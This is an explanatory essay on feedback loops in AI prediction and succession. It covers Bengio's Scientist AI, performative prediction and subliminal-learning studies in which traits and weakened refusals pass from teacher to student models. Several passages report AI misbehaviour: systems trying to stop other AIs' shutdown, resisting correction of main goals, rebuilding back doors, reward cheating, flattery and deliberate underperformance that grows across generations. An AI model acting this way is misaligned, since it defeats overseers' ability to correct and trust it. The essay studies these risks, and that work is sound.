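Suppose 1% of a large group of similar banks would fail each year if nobody published a forecast. Customers who read that their bank may fail withdraw their money, so each percentage point in the published forecast adds 0.8 percentage points to the failure rate. Every year, the developer retrains the predictor on the latest failures and publishes the new rate as the next forecast. This is the same recurrence with a = 0.8 and b = 1. If the first forecast is zero, the forecast reaches about 4.5% after ten retrainings and settles at 5%.

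At 5%, the forecast is calibrated, because 5% of the banks fail. But four out of five of those failures happen only because of the forecast, and comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal this. If customers were more nervous and each point of forecast risk added 1.2 points to the failure rate, the forecast would reach 26% after ten retrainings and keep climbing until every bank failed.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a general condition for repeated retraining to settle in *Performative Prediction* (2020). It uses three quantities:

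- ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes.
- β measures how sharply the slope of the training loss can change when the data or the model changes.
- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its best value.

Retraining settles on one stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1.

The left-hand side corresponds to a, and each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most this number. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition is only that each point in the forecast must add less than one point to the failure rate. The theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have, so it can't guarantee that retraining a real predictor will settle on a stable model. A stable model can also be harmful, as the 5% forecast was.

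The Scientist AI doesn't need repeated retraining to find a forecast that allows for its own effects. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an action whose consequences the predictor can estimate beforehand. The software around the predictor looks for a value q that satisfies

q = Q(event | publish q).

The forecast should still be right after people have reacted to it. For the first group of banks, this requirement gives a forecast of 5% straight away. For the more nervous customers, the only consistent forecast is 100%, and publishing it would make it come true. Withholding it would leave the risk at 1%, so a guardrail that compares publishing with withholding should block the answer.

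Some questions have several consistent answers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio gives the example of an election in which voters trust an AI so much that they back whichever candidate it predicts will win, so either prediction would be correct. In the paper's proposal, the surrounding software chooses between such answers and must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. If no answer is consistent, the software can release the one closest to consistent. Leaving the choice to the software keeps it out of the predictor's training, but somebody still has to write the criteria. A safety check may find no difference in harm between the two candidates, and then the only neutral option is to withhold the forecast.

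The method also requires the predictor to estimate people's reactions well. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. No one knows how well that would prepare a predictor for a bank run or an election.

### How old answers reach the next predictor

The effects of the Scientist AI's answers can't feed back into the current training run, but Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record those effects and include them in a larger dataset for the next run. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to take in new observations. A predictor that never learned from events after its release would soon be out of date.

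A predictor's forecasts can distort the data used to train the next predictor. Suppose a certain kind of agent causes 100 incidents a year, and the laboratory sets its monitoring budget according to the predictor's forecast. The budget is so small that each year staff record only 80% as many incidents as forecast. The predictor starts with a correct forecast of 100, and the laboratory retrains it each year on the recorded number. After ten years, the forecast is about 11, although the agents still cause 100 incidents a year.

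If a, the share of the error that passes to the next round, is below 1, the error eventually stops growing, but it can still be too large to tolerate. In this example a is only 0.8, but each round adds 20 missed incidents, so the error settles at 100. By then the predictor expects no incidents and staff record none.

A well-built Scientist AI should resist this error because its task is to explain why the records look as they do, and weak monitoring explains a short list of incidents as well as safe agents do. But the dataset has to include how closely the laboratory monitored its agents. Without that information, even a perfect posterior would give little reason to suspect that anything is missing from the records.

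Any such drift should at least be accidental, because consequence-invariant training gives the current predictor no incentive to shape the later data. Bengio contrasts this with older proposals to reward an AI for correctly predicting the future. Such an AI could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict, and in his most extreme example it would do so by killing everyone.

### Whether successors correct small flaws or enlarge them

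When autonomous researchers train and assess their own successors, a flaw can pass to the next generation more directly, through the training data, the tests, the code and the choice of which problems to study. Opinions differ on whether *a* would then be above or below 1.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an influential argument for the optimistic view in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017). A roughly corrigible system, one with the goal of helping its developers stay in control, should also help them find its remaining faults. It would report problems, keep its reasoning open to inspection and help build successors that are easier to correct. Christiano described this as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that developers would only need to get the first system close enough to corrigible for it and its successors to become more so.

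Suppose an autonomous researcher has learned to describe its results a little too favourably, but wants the staff to know the truth. When it notices the habit, it can warn them and remove flattering examples from its successor's training data. The next agent then has less of the flaw, so *a* is below 1.

The argument is weaker when the agent can't recognise the flaw. An AI researcher that sincerely but wrongly believes short tests predict how a system behaves over several weeks won't report that belief as a flaw, and will build it into its successor's tests and training data. Unless somebody else finds the mistake, the value of a is about 1 for this flaw, and may be higher if each generation cites the previous one's results as further support.

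The flaw may also be in the agent's willingness to be corrected. A slightly corrigible agent might help with repairs that barely affect its goals but resist the one that would change its main goal. Or it might accept being shut down but have no reason to make its successors accept it too, like the agent with the balanced shutdown reward that Soares and colleagues described.

Training can also work against the basin, because it can reward cheating, as OpenAI's training did before the Hugging Face attack. If training rewards every generation for looking successful, it may add flaws faster than a cooperative agent removes them. Christiano's argument makes correction plausible for flaws that a well-meaning agent can see, but it doesn't include a figure for how close to corrigible the first system has to be.

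Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) considers when developers could hand safety research over to AI entirely. Roughly, the agents must be at least as good at the work as the people they replace, and developers must have grounds to rely on them without supervision. Those grounds could be evidence that the agents are aligned and will stay so until they finish the task, or developers could rely on automated controls that the agents cannot subvert.

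Comparing agents with human researchers is more practical than demanding perfection, since people also make mistakes. But an agent can meet both conditions at the handover and drift afterwards. The requirement that alignment lasts is the hardest to test because it covers every generation the agents go on to build. If each generation multiplies the error by a = 1.2, an error too small to matter at the handover is more than six times as large after ten generations, even without new errors.

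Bengio opposes letting untrusted models design their successors at all. He told 80,000 Hours that people could miss a back door because AI systems will write code and algorithms too complicated to read in full. He also pointed to experiments in which AI systems, against instructions, tried to stop people from shutting down other AI systems. A model inclined to protect others like it is a poor choice for inspecting its successor.

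A back door only has to survive from one generation to the next, even if it doesn't grow. An agent with a lasting goal would have a reason to rebuild it if staff removed it, so staff would face resistance that they wouldn't face when correcting an unintentional error.

Bengio argues that nobody can offer strong assurance that the companies' current methods will succeed, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high. He doesn't claim to know that the methods will fail. His argument is therefore about who has to prove what before AI takes over the design work. A laboratory that thinks its rivals will go ahead anyway may accept the same facts and still decide differently.

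### Traits that pass through training data

In experiments reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

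A laboratory could therefore remove every visible sign of a flaw from its training data and still pass the flaw on. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. It generally required the teacher and student to share a base model, the version before this extra training.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a student on filtered numbers the teacher had generated. They trained the next student on that student's numbers, and so on. Each student started as a fresh copy of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured how often each model mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal, and how strongly its internal activity had moved in the same direction as the teachers'.

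| Generation | Answers that mentioned owls | Internal trace compared with the original teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 56–58% |

The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers, so the last generation's rate of 21.1% is clearly inherited. Each step passed on only part of the trait, averaging 86% between generations one and five and 93% between generations five and ten. If the share had stayed at 86%, about 14% of the last generation's answers would have mentioned owls. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears or levels off.

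The trait could also be present without showing in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default opening instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the internal trace remained on every test question. A laboratory that tested only those answers would have concluded that the trait was gone. The researchers then took the average difference between a student's internal activity and the original model's, and added it to the original model as it answered. At the strongest setting, still without the instructions, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers.

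Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because an unusually large share of the teachers' answers passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly text, so little data reached the first student and the trait died out at once. The ten-generation figures therefore come from chains where conditions favored inheritance.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it comes from LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. A student model trained on numbers from a teacher set up to favor wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions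 as in training, but in about 13% without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect even when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found that teacher and student don't need to share starting weights, data, size or architecture. They counted a transfer when a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. Transfer occurred in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their data in a different order, it occurred in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A new base model therefore greatly weakens this kind of inheritance but doesn't rule it out.

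Flaws more serious than a preference for owls can also pass from teacher to student. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two small models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained students only on those models' answers to harmless questions. In one model family, the student took on up to 61% of the teacher's decline in safety. In the other, the student took on almost none of the decline until the teacher was badly compromised, when the share reached 32%. These shares are rough estimates for a single round of teacher-to-student training, and the study didn't test whether the effect builds up over several rounds.

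*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment passed from teacher to students even when the students produced their own text and the teacher only scored it. An autonomous researcher that grades its successor's answers might pass on misalignment in the same way, so having the successor write its own training examples wouldn't be a complete defence.

### What made a trait grow

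In all these experiments, a trait stayed the same or faded as it passed from teacher to student. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which a trait grows. They planted seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and general misalignment, and repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output, which in this case could openly express the trait.

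When every round started from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 runs, in which models learned from their predecessors' documents, only 12 showed amplification, which Roe and colleagues defined as a gain of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Small changes usually removed the effect. In one case, ten repetitions with different random choices produced no amplification. The amplified models also tended to become incoherent, and one ended up writing almost nothing but emojis, which staff would easily notice.

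Traits did grow, across a wide range of settings, when each round continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. The models often still wrote fairly coherently as this happened. Starting each round from the original model largely stopped the growth, so a laboratory could lower *a* by building each generation from a clean base instead of repeatedly adjusting the last one.

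Roe and colleagues warn that flattery could grow in this way if a company keeps updating a model on feedback from users who like being flattered. Deliberate underperformance on tests could also grow if training rewards caution. In an autonomous researcher, flattery would make its reports too pleasing, and deliberate underperformance would hide what its successor can do.

These experiments used small models and datasets, and traits that the researchers had planted, so the exact rates may not apply to a leading laboratory's systems. They also cover only part of what a successor inherits. The false belief about short tests can pass openly through a test suite that everyone reuses, without any hidden signal in lists of numbers. Starting from a clean base model wouldn't remove that belief or a back door in the training software.

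### Whether the predictor plan escapes the chain

The plan avoids much of this inheritance as long as people design the systems and the predictor only answers questions. A laboratory can train each new predictor from scratch on records of the world, without teaching it to copy its predecessor's answers. This resembles the clean restarts in the experiments by Roe and colleagues. The effects of past forecasts on people's decisions and on later records still carry over.

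The first predictor would still inherit some judgments from existing AI, because language models would help decide which statements it treats as true. In the interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested that a rough early version could use language models, with some human oversight, to label who said what and select a set of well-established facts. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. A false statement in that set could do more damage than a false claim by a named author, because the predictor takes the set as given but can treat the author's claim as uncertain. Bengio and colleagues accept that sorting errors will occur, and recommend data checks and more cautious answers.

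Once people use the predictor to develop safe agents, those agents could do research on still more capable ones. From then on, errors can pass from agent to agent, as they do in the plan that starts with autonomous researchers. With the predictor plan, this would start later and perhaps with a smaller error.

The value of a better start depends on a. Suppose the agents in one plan begin with an error of 10 and those in the other begin with none, and each generation multiplies the error it inherits by a and adds 1. If a is 0.8, the errors after ten generations are 5.5 and 4.5, so the advantage has almost gone. If a is 1.2, the plan with the worse start reaches an error of 26 after four generations, while the other takes ten. The better start doesn't stop the growth, but it delays it by six generations, which could be valuable if people use the time to improve their checks.

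The predictor could do more good by separately checking every generation, because that would lower a itself. Wiblin argued that a judge built very differently from the agents it assesses is less likely to side with them, and Bengio agreed. This favours keeping the predictor's training apart from the agents' work. If agents write its training code, select its data or sort claims from facts, their mistakes can enter the check that is supposed to catch them.

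Bengio's plan to train the agent and its guardrail as one network would reduce that separation. The same error could then lead the network both to propose a dangerous successor and to rate it as safe. A laboratory could keep an older, separately trained predictor as a second judge. That predictor would share fewer of the newer network's mistakes, but it would have to assess systems more capable than any in its data.
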